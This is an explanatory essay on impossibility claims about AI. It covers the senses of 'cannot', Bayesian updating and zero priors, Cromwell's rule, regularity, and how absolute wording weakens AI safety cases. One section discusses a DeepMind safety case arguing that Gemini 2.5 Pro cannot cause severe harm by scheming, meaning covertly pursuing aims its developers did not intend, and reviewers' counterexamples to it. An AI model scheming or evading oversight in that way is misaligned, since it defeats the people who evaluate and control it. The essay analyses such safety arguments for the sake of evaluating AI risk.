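# Calling AI outcomes impossible: zero probabilities, the record of "AI will never" claims, and the wording of safety cases

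## What "impossible" means in an argument about AI

An impossibility claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that some outcome cannot happen, not just that it is unlikely. People on every side of the AI debate make such claims. Skeptics have held that machines will never have some ability, developers have argued that a particular system cannot cause a particular harm, and some theorists hold that nobody can make a sufficiently advanced AI safe. Judging these claims requires some philosophy, because "cannot" has several meanings, and some probability theory, because evidence may not be able to change the mind of someone who treats an outcome as strictly impossible.

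### Four senses of "cannot"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what can't happen or can't be done, each true for a different reason. Nobody can be both married and a bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. A traveler cannot get from London to New York within an hour, because nobody has built a fast enough plane. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence rules him out. A speaker can consistently call something impossible in one of these senses and possible in another. For example, no passenger today can make the one-hour flight, but no law of physics forbids it.

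Someone who says "this model cannot do T" could mean it in any of the four senses. Here the model is a trained program, such as the one behind a chatbot, and T is a task. What they have to show to establish the claim depends on which sense they mean.

An AI outcome may be impossible because logic rules it out. On the standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposition is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever finish running. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes his result in a survey of theorems that bear on the field. The proof covers every program, including models that nobody has trained yet, and no test could strengthen it. But it applies only to the task exactly as worded, which requires a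 correct answer for every program. A model that gave the right answer for nearly all the programs people write, and no answer for the rest, would not contradict Turing's theorem.

Physics may rule out T. *The Epistemology of Modality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines something as physically possible if it is logically consistent with the laws of physics, so a train running at 150 miles per hour qualifies. Suppose T is replying within one minute, from a computer on Mars, to a question from Earth. T is then physically impossible, because a signal at the speed of light takes about three minutes to travel between the planets even when they are closest. This argument depends on a law of nature, a distance and the computer's location, all of which are facts about the world that someone has to check. The location is the weakest premise, because the argument no longer applies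 if a copy of the model runs in orbit around Earth.

In a weaker sense, "impossible" means that no known way of prompting the model, giving it tools or training it further gets it to do T. The evidence for this is a survey of known methods, which needs a date because a new method can make the claim false even if the model hasn't changed. Claims about safety research can have this sense too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testing cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, but they restrict the claim to "the current paradigm", in which evaluators judge a model by its observed behavior.

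Very often, though, the speaker's only evidence is that somebody tried T and the model failed. In the encyclopedia's account of that kind of "cannot", a person's evidence, together with perfect reasoning, must be enough to exclude the alternative, and a failed test seldom is. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, the language model GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (bugs that let data spill past the memory set aside for it). Project Naptime then ran the same model with new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and guides it through a task step by step. The success rate rose to 71% with one attempt and to 100% with several. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the first published result that GPT-4 Turbo cannot exploit most buffer overflows.

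So tests give a lower bound on what a model can do. A failure doesn't show that the model can't do the task, because someone else might get it to succeed. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies this point to developers' evaluations, which measure what the developer's own prompts, scaffolding and training budget brought out. An outsider with more computing power or better ideas may bring out more. Some failures have nothing to do with ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists policy refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure faults among the things that can stop an AI agent partway through a task. It also warns that benchmarks can make a model look more capable than it is, since their tasks resemble the ones that current training methods handle best and leave out much of the mess of real work. A pass therefore proves only that the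 model can do the task tested, which may not be T.

Whether a model can do T also depends on what counts as doing T. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of a capability only given a theory of what being capable at the task means, and that evaluators usually leave this theory unstated. For example, a model that succeeds on one try in fifty cannot do the job of a surgeon's assistant, but it can do the job for a burglar who is able to retry all night without penalty.

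Tests that find nothing can still be informative. Barnett and Thiergart accept that where the worry is misuse by people, evaluators need only find what those people could find, so a team better than any likely attacker could in principle learn a good deal from finding nothing. They think current evaluations are well short of that standard. They are even more pessimistic about systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out.

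People most easily confuse the senses of "impossible" when a result passes from one reader to the next. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. It describes a made-up but typical case. A clinical study tests a small, cheap model with no reasoning mode, tools or web search, and the abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then runs the headline that AI fails at it, and a doctor who reads both concludes that language models are unable to diagnose. "Not seen in this test" has become a claim about a whole technology, and only 18.4% of the full papers give the date of testing, which a reader would need to correct the error. The audit did not rerun the experiments, so it does not show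 that newer models would have passed. Gringras and Salahshoor state that how far a tested model is behind the best available one does not measure how far a paper's conclusion is from the truth.

### Credence, and how evidence moves it

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. A person's credence before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and their credence afterward is the posterior. Conditioning means replacing the prior credence in a hypothesis with the hypothesis's probability given the evidence, calculated using Bayes' theorem. The idea behind this rule, according to the handbook chapter *Conditionalization*, is that if a person would give a hypothesis a certain probability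 on the supposition that an event occurs, they should adopt that probability when they learn that it did occur.

For example, suppose that 20 out of every 100 models like this one can do T, so the prior probability that this model can do T is 0.2. Models that can do T pass the evaluators' test only half the time, and models that can't do T never pass. Out of 100 models, all 80 that lack the ability will fail, and so will 10 of the 20 that have it. That makes 90 failures, 10 of them by models that can do T. If this model fails, the posterior is therefore 10/90, or about 0.11, which is roughly half the prior but still far from zero.

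The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For the hypothesis "this model cannot do T", a failed test has probability 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 if it is false, so the ratio is 2. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the posterior odds, so odds of 4 to 1 against the ability become 8 to 1. If the test missed the ability only one time in twenty, the ratio would be 20 and the odds would become 80 to 1, leaving a credence of about 0.012 that the model can do T.

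Two points from the example apply to real evaluations. A pass would have shown that the model has the ability, since no model without it passes, and this is the lower bound again, expressed in numbers. A second failure on the mediocre test would double the odds again only if the two runs were independent. If poor scaffolding hid the ability in the first run, the same scaffolding will probably hide it in the second.

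### Zero, nearly zero and unlikely

Ordinary language doesn't distinguish small probabilities well. In March 1951 Sherman Kent, who worked on intelligence estimates at the CIA, warned with his colleagues that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". A senior reader at the State Department took the phrase to mean odds much lower than the 65 to 35 in favor that Kent had in mind. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) proposed a chart to fix the vocabulary. "Impossibility" means 0%, "almost certainly not" means about 7%, give or take 5 points, and "unlikely" means about one chance in four, which is more than many readers would guess. "Possible" covers everything between impossibility and certainty, and Kent wanted writers to use the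 word without an adjective.

The chart has no name for the band between zero and about 2%, and much of the argument about AI concerns probabilities in that band. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety target under which a system is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. A developer who claims to meet that target is making an extraordinarily strong claim, but the probability is still above zero, and better evidence could raise it. Conditioning on new evidence can't raise a credence of exactly zero. This is the reason for Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to give probability 0 or 1 only to what logic settles. Under that rule, "cannot" justifies a zero only when it means logically impossible. If it means that an outcome would require exceeding the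 speed of light, the probability should be very close to zero. If it means that a system failed a test, the probability should fall only as far as the test's likelihood ratio allows.

Anyone who is certain that something will happen gives probability zero to its not happening, because a person's credences in a proposition and its negation must sum to 1. "Inevitable", "guaranteed" and "only a matter of time" are therefore impossibility claims when people mean them literally, even without the word "cannot".

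### Ruling out danger and ruling out safety

Some impossibility claims about AI rule out a danger, such as the claim that a capability will never appear or that a system cannot fail in a certain way. These claims matter most in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The wording of a safety case matters because a company's board or a regulator acts on the claim as written, and a claim of "no risk" needs far more support than a claim of "a low risk".

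*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" from a framework for AI safety cases, and criticizes the framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim with no argument to connect the two. The word "no" is at least as serious a problem. Such a claim usually rests on an inability argument, the part of a safety case that says a model lacks the capability to cause the harm. If the evidence for that argument consists of tests that the model failed, no number of them can show that the risk is zero.

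A single counterexample can also refute an absolute premise. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. One premise was that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", from which DeepMind inferred that a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 an erroneous software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss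 is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike loss is above it. DeepMind could fairly reply that it meant deliberate sabotage and that both cases were accidents, but that would change the premise in the safety case, and a saboteur with the same access could presumably have pushed the same update.

Other impossibility claims rule out safety, such as the claim that no one can control an advanced AI or, in the most extreme form, that catastrophe is certain. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude from their survey that theorems about the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. But they mark the uncontrollability of AI as proven only "under degenerate conditions", and the claim that people cannot reliably interrupt an AI as unproven except under limited assumptions. Even a flawless proof that no one can guarantee a system's safety would not show how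 large the risk is. Bridges and aircraft come without 100% guarantees too, and the chance of disaster could still be one in a billion. Anyone who claims that catastrophe is certain gives probability zero to every future in which someone finds a method that works or people decide not to build the system, and needs an argument that excludes all of those futures.

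## Why a probability of zero cannot be revised, and why a tiny one rarely is

Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true, and P(E) is how probable the evidence is overall. If P(H) is 0, the top of the fraction is 0 whatever the evidence is, so the posterior is also 0 as long as P(E) is above zero. More evidence doesn't change this, because the posterior after one piece of evidence is the prior for the next. A prior of 1 is just as fixed, because it gives not-H a prior of 0.

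The condition on P(E) matters when someone is certain that a model cannot do task T and also certain that no model without that ability could pass a particular test. They must then give the model zero probability of passing. If it passes, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, and conditioning gives them no new credence. They have to abandon one of their two certainties, and they can't use Bayes' theorem to choose which.

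### Cromwell's rule

Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, derived the same result and thought it "unreasonably rigid to fly in the face of all evidence". The usual rules of probability allow a zero prior, so he proposed an extra rule that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should get probability zero (infinite cases have problems of their own). He suggested naming the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who had camped with his army outside Edinburgh in August 1650 and wanted the Church of Scotland to stop supporting the return of Charles II. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page by Cambridge statisticians, Cromwell asked the churchmen, who assumed they were acting on the word of God, to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

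Lindley's best-known illustration is in his book *Making Decisions*. He advises leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise, an army of astronauts could return with samples of the cheese and the reader would have no reason to change their mind.

Questions that logic settles are exempt from the rule against assigning probability zero. Someone who has accurately calculated the millionth digit of pi, for example, may give the other nine digits probability zero. Lindley later stated this exemption formally in *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000), writing that the probability of A given B should equal 1 only if A is a logical consequence of B.

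People can break Cromwell's rule without calling anything impossible. In Lindley's example, a scientist models a sequence of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. A hundred zeros come up in a row, and the scientist still gives the next digit a probability of one half of being a 1, because fixing the chance at one half gave probability zero to every biased coin. A more flexible scientist allows for any bias and learns from the hundred zeros. But if the digits strictly alternate, this scientist also keeps predicting one half, because the model doesn't let a digit depend on the one before. Adding that dependence handles alternating digits, but not a repeating pattern such as 011, 011, 011. Lindley advised working with a simple model while giving it a probability a little below 1, and being ready to drop it. A forecaster whose model of AI progress has no term for new training methods is in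 the same position as the first scientist.

Such a person may also not notice that anything is wrong. Lindley cites a theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid, which shows that anyone who updates by Bayes' theorem has probability 1 of being well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. But Lindley points out that this probability is the person's own. The scientist with the fair-coin model is therefore also sure of being well calibrated.

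### Three observers and the same reports

Ada, Ben and Cleo disagree about whether a model can do a task, T. Ada gives it probability 0, Ben one in a million and Cleo one in a hundred. They then read a series of reports, each from a different team, that the model did T. All three accept that such a report is ten times as likely if the model can do T as if it can't, and that the teams' errors are independent. So each report multiplies the odds that the model can do T by 10.

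Cleo starts at odds of 1 to 99, and two reports take her to 100 to 99, or about even. Ben starts at 1 to 999,999 and needs six reports to reach about even odds. Ada starts at 0 to 1 and stays there because, as Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out, multiplying 0 to 1 by any finite likelihood ratio gives 0 to 1 again.

| Reports read | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
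| 0 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.9999 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.999999 |

Before the reports came in, Ada and Ben would have been hard to tell apart. Both would have said that the model can't do T, and both would have turned down the same bets at any ordinary odds. But Ben needs only four more reports to reach Cleo's current probability, and no number of reports would bring Ada to it.

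Evidence of this kind couldn't have put Ada at zero in the first place, because someone who starts strictly between 0 and 1 and multiplies their odds by finite, nonzero ratios always stays there. The exception is evidence that a hypothesis forbids. For example, a single tail refutes the hypothesis that a coin has two heads, but the observer reaches zero only if they are certain they saw a tail.

Lindley thought that zero probabilities also hinder science. Two scientists who disagree can often more or less settle the question with an experiment whose results would be probable on one hypothesis and improbable on the other. If one of them gives the other's hypothesis probability zero, no experiment can settle it for that person. Ada could agree with Cleo about how to test the model, how to score the results and what the likelihood ratio is, and the test still couldn't change her mind.

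### Whether 0 and 1 are probabilities at all

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition. In decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, Cleo starts at about −20 and Ben at −60, and each report adds 10. Evidence against a hypothesis subtracts decibels. In an example from *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning about evidence, two witnesses who may be lying report a white ball and a third reports a black one. The first two reports each add 5.8 decibels to a hypothesis about which box the balls came from, and the third subtracts 6.7. If the odds start even, the total is 4.9 decibels, which is a probability of about 76%.

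The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this scale in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. On the ordinary scale, 0.9999 and 0.99999 are closer together than 0.502 and 0.503. In decibels, the first two are at 40 and 50, while the other two differ by about 0.02. Yudkowsky considers decibels the more natural measure because the distance between two credences is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. In decibels, 0 is at minus infinity and 1 is at plus infinity, so reaching either would take infinitely strong evidence. He proposes excluding both from the probabilities, just as mathematicians exclude infinity from the integers.

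Yudkowsky admits that this would upset probability theorists, who would have to rederive many theorems that rely on the probabilities of all possible outcomes adding up to exactly 1. He answers that nobody has a complete list of outcomes, since even a die might land on its edge or get hit by a meteor. That is true of the list "1 to 6", but "the die shows 1 to 6, or it doesn't" is complete by logic alone, and refusing to give it probability 1 breaks a lot of mathematics for no benefit. Yudkowsky's argument about evidence supports Cromwell's rule, which keeps 0 and 1 for mathematics but advises against using them for claims about the world.

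He would extend the doubt to arithmetic. de Blanc (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, quotes him as saying that nobody could be 99.99% confident even that "53 is a prime number", because a person who made 10,000 independent statements like it would be wrong more than once. The doubt is about the person's reliability, so it also applies to anyone who relies on an argument that might contain a mistake.

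### How possible error caps the evidence

Ben's probability rose from one in a million to even odds because the teams made their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a report of success would appear 1% of the time even if the model can't do T, because the test questions leaked into its training data and it memorized the answers. Even if a model that can do T always produced such a report, the likelihood ratio would be only 100, however careful the report looks. That would raise Ben's probability from one in a million to about one in ten thousand, and Cleo's to about even odds.

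A second report would take Ben to one in a hundred if the second team had written its own questions. But if both teams used the leaked set, the same leak would mislead both. Two reports, or even two hundred, would then still appear together 1% of the time for a model that can't do T. The ratio for all the reports combined is therefore at most 100, and Ben stays at one in ten thousand no matter how many more teams use the leaked set.

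Each additional report of success makes independent mistakes a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the mistake the teams share. If each team also has its own one-in-ten chance of wrongly reporting a success, and a model with the ability always succeeds, the combined ratio is about 9 after one report, 50 after two and 91 after three, and it never reaches 100. The first three reports therefore give Ben almost all the evidence he can get from tests of this design.

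Too much agreement can weaken a case. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In the occasional biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the chance of bias is 1% and the odds of guilt start out even, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. The probability starts to fall after the first few witnesses, because unbiased witnesses should have disagreed by then about a guilty suspect. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three. For the same reason, a report that a model succeeded on every attempt at a hard task, where a capable model should sometimes fail, is grounds to suspect the test.

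Ordinary evidence can still establish some very improbable claims. The chance that a particular ticket wins a ten-million-ticket lottery is one in ten million, but people rightly believe the newspaper when it prints the winning number. Suppose the newspaper gets the number wrong 1% of the time. A misprint could produce any of the other numbers, so the chance of it producing this one is about one in a billion, and the likelihood ratio is close to a billion. Leaked test questions are different because they produce the same report that real ability would. So the cap depends on how often errors produce this particular report, which may be far less often than they occur overall.

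### Mrs Stewart's telepathy

If Ben reads two hundred reports and still thinks there is only a one in ten thousand chance that the model has the ability, he must explain the reports some other way. The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked out what that explanation is, using a case of apparent telepathy, in "Queer uses for probability theory", a chapter of his book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003).

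Jaynes asks how strongly to believe that a Mr Smith has perfect extrasensory perception (ESP) and can always guess which number someone has written down. "To say zero is too dogmatic", he writes, but people have no feel for very small probabilities. He therefore uses a method from the statistician I. J. Good, imagining an experiment and asking how much evidence would leave him undecided. Jaynes puts his own credence at −100 decibels, or one in ten billion. If Mr Smith is guessing single digits, each correct guess adds 10 decibels, so Jaynes would be undecided after ten correct guesses in a row, provided that ESP and luck were the only possible explanations.

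The real data came from experiments that Soal and Bateman reported in 1954. Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. Over 37,100 trials, luck alone should have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. She got 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations above that. The hypothesis that she had just enough telepathy to be right 25.36% of the time makes her score roughly 10^136 times as probable as luck does. That ratio would far outweigh a prior of one in ten billion. *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, the chapter's section on her case, points out that a researcher who didn't initially consider ESP especially improbable would end up giving it a probability with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

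Jaynes still didn't believe it, and he argued that his disbelief was rational. The calculation compares telepathy with luck and nothing else. Perhaps the record keepers made mistakes, or Mrs Stewart used a little mirror that the experimenters missed, or they left out her bad days, or someone made up the whole experiment. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and supposes that deception could produce a score of 9,410 about as easily as telepathy could. The data then can't favor either of them over the other, and luck is out of the running, which leaves approximately

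P(telepathy | data) = P(telepathy) / (P(telepathy) + P(deception))

with the priors on the right-hand side. The enormous figure of 10^136 has canceled out. If the prior for deception is one in a thousand, Jaynes's one in ten billion for telepathy rises to one in ten million and stays there. Deception rises from one in a thousand to near certainty. It started as a dead hypothesis, one too improbable for anybody to bother listing, and the surprising data revived it. A more impressive score would only have made Jaynes surer that something was wrong with the experiment. He credits Laplace with noticing the effect two centuries ago, in people whose stories of miracles made their listeners believe them less.

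Lindley writes that every observation is unusual in some way, so when data look incredible under a model, the question is whether a reasonable alternative explains them. If a supposedly random sequence alternates strictly between 0 and 1, an alternative is easy to find, but if the ones fall exactly on the prime-numbered places, he sees none and concludes that something unusual has happened. Jaynes could have suggested that someone who knows the primes typed out the sequence.

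The same thing can happen to the three observers. Suppose each of them gives one chance in a thousand to a leak that would let a model without the ability pass as easily as a model with it. They then read six reports that together favor real ability over a series of independent mistakes by a million to one, but don't favor it over a leak. Cleo ends up about 91% sure that the model can do T, while Ben is 99.8% sure that there was a leak and Ada is 99.9% sure. All three updated correctly, and each report was evidence for the ability by everyone's original reckoning, but Ben and Cleo now disagree more sharply than when they started. Theorems about when shared evidence brings people closer to agreement have to exclude cases like this one.

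At this stage Ada and Ben again look alike, but an audit would make their views diverge. Suppose investigators search the training data for the questions and find none, a result ten thousand times as probable if there was no leak as if there was one. Ben goes back to roughly even odds on T. Ada has no other explanation left, so she now has to believe that six independent teams happened to make the same mistake, which she had considered a million-to-one coincidence.

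Another common rival to "the model can do T" is "that isn't real T". People who say this may mean that the test measured something easier, in which case they can describe a test that would measure the real thing. Or they may change what T means after every success. Their near-zero credence then applies to a new proposition each time, so reports of success can never count against it. We can tell which they are doing if they write down what would count as T before anyone runs the test.

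### How true reports overcome disbelief

Jaynes's argument justifies the skeptic's reasoning, but the skeptic's conclusion can still be false. Educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed meteorites as folklore because stones falling from the sky seemed absurd to anyone who knew mechanics. The fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that Biot and other French scientists could study, and changed educated opinion, including Laplace's.

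The same thing happened to Jaynes. In 1987 he and his student G. L. Bretthorst had a new method for estimating frequencies in signals such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance. Its resolution was orders of magnitude better than the standard method's, and they said so. Jaynes later thought that people would have believed a claim of a 50% improvement at once. Instead, colleagues found it more probable that the two were charlatans than that any method could be so good. He and Bretthorst won them over by giving away their programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves.

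More card guesses by Mrs Stewart, or more results from the same laboratory, would have done little to persuade Jaynes and Bretthorst. A skeptic needs evidence that would look different if the rival explanation were true. Persi Diaconis (1978), a statistician and former magician, found that the flaws in ESP experiments are hard to recognize from the published records and often came to light through skilled observers who were in the room. He recommended regularly using magicians and psychologists as observers. For claims about AI, the nearest equivalents are test questions written after the model's training ended, outsiders who watch the evaluation, and access that lets skeptics set their own problems. One report obtained in this way can do more to change Ben's mind than a hundred repetitions of the original test.

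### What earns a near-zero credence

Many near-zero credences are correct, and a skeptic who holds one is not necessarily being dogmatic. For example, it is reasonable to give less than one in a billion to a computer on Mars answering a question from Earth within a minute, because the signals would have to travel faster than light. The cap on evidence helps explain why. Physicists have tested the speed of light as a limit in many kinds of experiment, using different instruments that could go wrong in different ways. The results therefore share few errors, so their likelihood ratios can be multiplied almost in full, and a few dozen modest ones are enough to justify a very small probability.

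A series of failed tests justifies much less confidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that every test in the series has the same flaw, such as scaffolding that hides the ability whenever it exists. A model that can do T would then fail all the tests at least 1% of the time, so the failures can multiply the odds against the ability by at most 100. Someone who began with a credence of 0.2 that the model can do T could lower it to about 0.0025, or one in 400. Reaching one in a million would take another kind of evidence, such as an account of what T requires and why the model lacks it.

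Counting cases is also a slow way to justify a tiny probability. If nothing is known except that n events have all gone the ordinary way, a standard calculation gives the next one a probability of 1/(n+2) of being an exception. A thousand failed attempts therefore justify a probability of about one in a thousand that the next will succeed, and one in a million takes about a million failures under conditions like those of the next attempt. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) adds the possibility that the reports themselves are false. If n reports describe the ordinary event and one describes the exception, the probability that the exception happened then approaches one half as n grows, whereas the simple calculation goes to zero. This is because a longer record makes exceptions and false reports less probable at about the same rate.

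The figure of one half probably doesn't carry over to AI, where a company has more reason to falsely announce a success than a failure. But it does show that a near-zero credence based on a good record is different from Ada's zero. If the record deserves trust because the people reporting it are reliable, their first report of an exception deserves trust too.

A more practical defense of zero concerns decisions. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to fix the probability of a very improbable outcome, and that people sometimes have good reason to round it down to 0. Rounding down avoids a known problem with maximizing expected value, which can recommend almost any long shot if the possible gain is big enough. Ben could reasonably round down when he decides what to spend money on this year. But if he carries the zero into his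 next update, no later evidence can raise it, so he should record "below one in ten thousand" and update from that instead. Coarse evidence is also a reason to avoid very small numbers. If Ben's evidence can't distinguish one in ten thousand from one in a million, he has no basis for the smaller figure.

People who say "never" about AI seldom attach a number to it, and they may not know whether they mean Ada's zero or Ben's one in a million. They can use Good's device to find out, by trying to describe a set of test results that would leave them undecided. Six independent reports would be enough for Ben, but Ada can't describe any results that would be enough for her.

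## Whether every possibility must receive some probability

Ada can't raise her probability from zero, but she might answer that zero was the right place to start. Whether it was depends on a requirement called regularity, which Hájek's *Staying Regular?* states as a schema: if X is possible, then the probability of X is positive. It follows that only a proposition that couldn't be false may have probability 1. Cromwell's rule is much the same requirement, offered as practical advice. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who violates regularity is irrational, and part of the disagreement is about what "possible" means.

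### Four meanings of "possible"

In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang distinguishes four versions of the requirement that every possibility receive some probability. Abner Shimony meant logical possibility. David Lewis meant metaphysical possibility, which is truth in at least one possible world (a complete way things could have been). Robert Stalnaker meant compatibility with what a person knows. Hájek states a doxastic version, about what a person believes, but doesn't endorse it. The table applies all four to Ada, who gives zero probability to "this model can do T".

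| Version | When a person may give zero | Does Ada comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Logic alone excludes the proposition | No |
| Metaphysical | The proposition is true in no possible world | Almost certainly not |
| Epistemic | The person knows that it is false | Only if she knows this |
| Doxastic | The person's beliefs exclude it | Yes |

The logical and metaphysical versions are so strict that they forbid a person from being certain that she exists, since she might never have been born. The metaphysical version is also too lax in some cases. On a common view, no possible world contains water that isn't H2O, so Lewis's version would have let a chemist be certain of the formula before doing any experiments.

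The doxastic version avoids these problems but permits certainty however thin the evidence. In Tang's example, someone who believes that no asteroid hit Earth in 400 BCE may be certain of it. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) tightens the definition, so that a proposition is possible for a person unless she is certain that it is false. Ada still complies, because she is certain. This version only requires her probabilities to match her certainties, whether or not those certainties are justified. A critic of Ada's zero therefore needs one of the other versions, or a separate argument that her evidence doesn't justify certainty.

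### The case for regularity

Lewis gives two reasons for regularity in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. First, he wants a person to be able to update on any proposition that is true in some possible world, and the usual definition of conditional probability, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), is undefined when P(B) is 0. Second, someone who started by giving some propositions zero probability and learned by conditioning would "stubbornly refuse to believe" them whatever the evidence. The philosopher Brian Skyrms made the same complaint in 1980.

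Shimony, in 1955, and Skyrms both used a betting argument for giving every possibility some probability. In an example, a ticket pays its holder $100 if the model does T. Ada thinks the ticket is worth nothing, so she should regard $0 as a fair selling price. But if she sells at that price, she can lose $100 and can't gain anything. Easwaran replies that credences determine which prices are good and which are bad, but needn't determine whether to trade at exactly the break-even price. So Ada can value the ticket at nothing and still refuse to sell it for $0, because she could only lose.

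Someone who gives an event zero probability should be willing to sell a ticket on it for one cent, even if the ticket pays out everything she owns, because she regards the cent as pure profit. That looks reckless, but Easwaran doubts that extreme stakes are a good guide, because they would make a tiny credence look reckless too. At a probability of one in a trillion, selling a million-dollar ticket for one cent is still a good deal on average. The argument from learning is harder to answer because it concerns the difference between zero and one in a trillion.

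### Darts, coins and spokes

The case against regularity begins with a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a square board. The vertical line through the exact middle lies inside a strip one-tenth as wide as the board, which has probability 1/10, and inside a strip one-thousandth as wide, which has probability 1/1,000. Since the strip can be made as narrow as we like, the line's probability must be below 1/n for every positive whole number n, and the only such real probability is 0. Yet the center of the dart could land on the line. Easwaran's more realistic example is a scientist who has narrowed a physical constant to a range of values. The scientist must give each exact value in the range a probability below every 1/n, though one of them is presumably correct.

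Lewis accepted such cases but denied that credences have to be ordinary real numbers. He allowed infinitesimals, which are above zero and below every 1/n. The logician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that a consistent number system, the hyperreals, can contain them. *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018) defends a full theory of probability that uses infinitesimals. On this theory, each ticket in a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number has probability 1/α, where α is an infinite number measuring how many tickets there are. The theory gives up countable additivity, the standard rule that the probabilities of an endless list of exclusive outcomes add up to the probability that one of them happens.

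In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that even infinitesimal probabilities can't preserve regularity for an endless run of heads. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, and someone else starts doing the same with a second fair coin one second later. Let x be the probability that the first coin always lands heads. The second coin is tossed in the same way, so it should also have probability x of always landing heads. The first coin's tosses after its opening one happen at the same times as the second coin's, so they should also have probability x of all landing heads. But for the first coin to land heads every time, its opening toss must also be heads, which halves the probability. So x = x/2, and the only solution is x = 0, in the hyperreals as in the real numbers.

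Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, reply that the result depends on numbering the tosses 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Dropping the first toss leaves a sequence of the same kind only under that numbering. Other mathematical models of a vast number of tosses include a last toss, so dropping the first one leaves a shorter sequence. They also note that nobody knows whether nature contains any infinite sequence.

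In *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, Matthew Parker, a philosopher of mathematics, uses a single throw of a dart at a round board. He describes a spoke from the center to the edge, a second spoke one radian (about 57 degrees) further around, a third one radian beyond that, and so on forever. No two spokes coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Rotating the pattern by one radian moves each spoke to where the next one was, which leaves the original pattern without its first spoke. Regularity requires the dart to have some probability of hitting that missing spoke, so it must be less likely to hit the rotated pattern than the original. Yet the throw favors no direction, and the two patterns differ only by a rotation.

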